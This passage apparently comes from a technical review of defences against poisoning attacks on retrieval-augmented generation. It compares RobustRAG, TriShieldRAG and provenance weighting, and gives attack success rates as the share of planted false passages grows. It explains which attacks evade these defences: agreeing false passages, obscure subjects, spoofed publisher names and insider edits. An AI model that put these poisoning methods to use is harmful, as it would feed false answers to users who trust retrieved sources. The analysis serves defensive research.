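RobustRAG took 27 seconds per question, compared with six for PRA-RAG. Qian's combination of defences cut SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 25.6%, but made the system six times slower. Even without an attack, TriShieldRAG discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions because its three models had worded their answers differently. A noise-trained model avoids most of the added delay because it answers in one call, which is a good reason to combine training with a faster filter.

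### When most passages agree on a falsehood

RobustRAG did much worse when there were enough false passages to fill the prompt. Chen and colleagues planted five false passages per question and had the system retrieve five, and the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against RobustRAG on 38% to 63% of Natural Questions examples. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply in that setting because it assumes that most of the retrieved passages are genuine.

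Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect of the share directly by choosing how many of the five passages were false. The results are for TriShieldRAG after the reformatted passages had evaded its first filter:

| False passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
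| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The system began to fail well before false passages formed a majority. Part of its trust score is higher for passages that share words with the others, and passages written to support the same false claim tend to repeat words. On Natural Questions, false passages scored better than genuine ones on this part of the score once they made up 21% of the list. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of web pages.

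Better methods could raise these thresholds, but a model can't always determine the correct answer from text alone. For example, seven passages might say Beckham joined LA Galaxy from Manchester United, while three say he joined from Real Madrid. In one scenario, he came from Real Madrid and an attacker wrote the seven. In another, he came from Manchester United and an attacker wrote the three. If the passages are word for word the same in both scenarios, a model that sees only the text must respond the same way, so it can't be correct in both.

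Training doesn't enable a model to detect a false passage that it has no way to check. A careful attacker can avoid clumsy edits and choose a subject that the model's memory doesn't cover, such as an obscure person or an event after its training. If all the retrieved passages agree, the model has no conflict to report. It could abstain whenever its memory can't confirm an answer, but then retrieval would no longer help with unfamiliar facts.

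### Evidence about the source

A system often has information beyond the text, such as who published a passage, when it appeared and who had permission to add it. The system could use this information, known as provenance, to tell seven pages on one new website apart from three pages by established publishers.

A simple calculation shows how source reliability can outweigh numbers. Suppose there are only two possible answers, both equally likely at first, and each source errs independently. A source that is right with probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)) to its answer:

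| Sources | Reliability of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three established publishers for Real Madrid | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Seven unknown pages for Manchester United | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| The same seven pages, if judged more reliable | 0.75 | 7.7 |

The publishers win if the unknown pages have a reliability of 0.60 but lose if the system overestimates it as 0.75. If one person wrote all seven pages, the pages aren't independent and should count as one source.

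TriShieldRAG's trust score includes provenance, but the test was unrealistically easy. Mohanty and colleagues labelled the planted passages "POISONED", which gave them a lower trust weight than ordinary passages. They acknowledge that a real system wouldn't know which passages deserve this label, and an attacker using an ordinary source name would avoid the penalty. Even with the label, a false passage received the highest trust score on 32% of Natural Questions examples when four of the five passages were false.

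Provenance may be more useful during retrieval than after it. An operator could limit how many retrieved passages come from one author, or reserve places in the results for publishers it has checked. This would lower the share of passages reaching the answering model that are false. These rules could also exclude the only page on an obscure subject, so they would have to suit the collection.

Fine-tuning could in principle teach an answering model to use source labels. Developers could give it the same ten passages twice, swapping the labels of the reliable and unreliable sources the second time and changing the target answer to match. A model that ignores the labels can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69, while one that uses them can bring the loss close to zero. If the questions were about invented people, the model couldn't rely on memory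 and wouldn't be taught falsehoods about real people.

RetRobust, RAAT and ATM train on the text of passages without source labels, so their results don't show whether training with those labels would work. The system would have to supply the labels separately from the text, because an attacker can write a respected newspaper's name into a passage. The tests should also include unfamiliar sources and reliable sources that make mistakes. Otherwise the model might learn a fixed list of trusted names, which an attacker could exploit by gaining access to one of those sources.

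Source labels also can't be used to detect a change made by someone with legitimate access. Mohanty and colleagues cite a case in which an insider changes a tax deduction in a genuine document from $15,000 to $15,500. The document still comes from the right source, so detecting the change requires an independent record of the correct figure.
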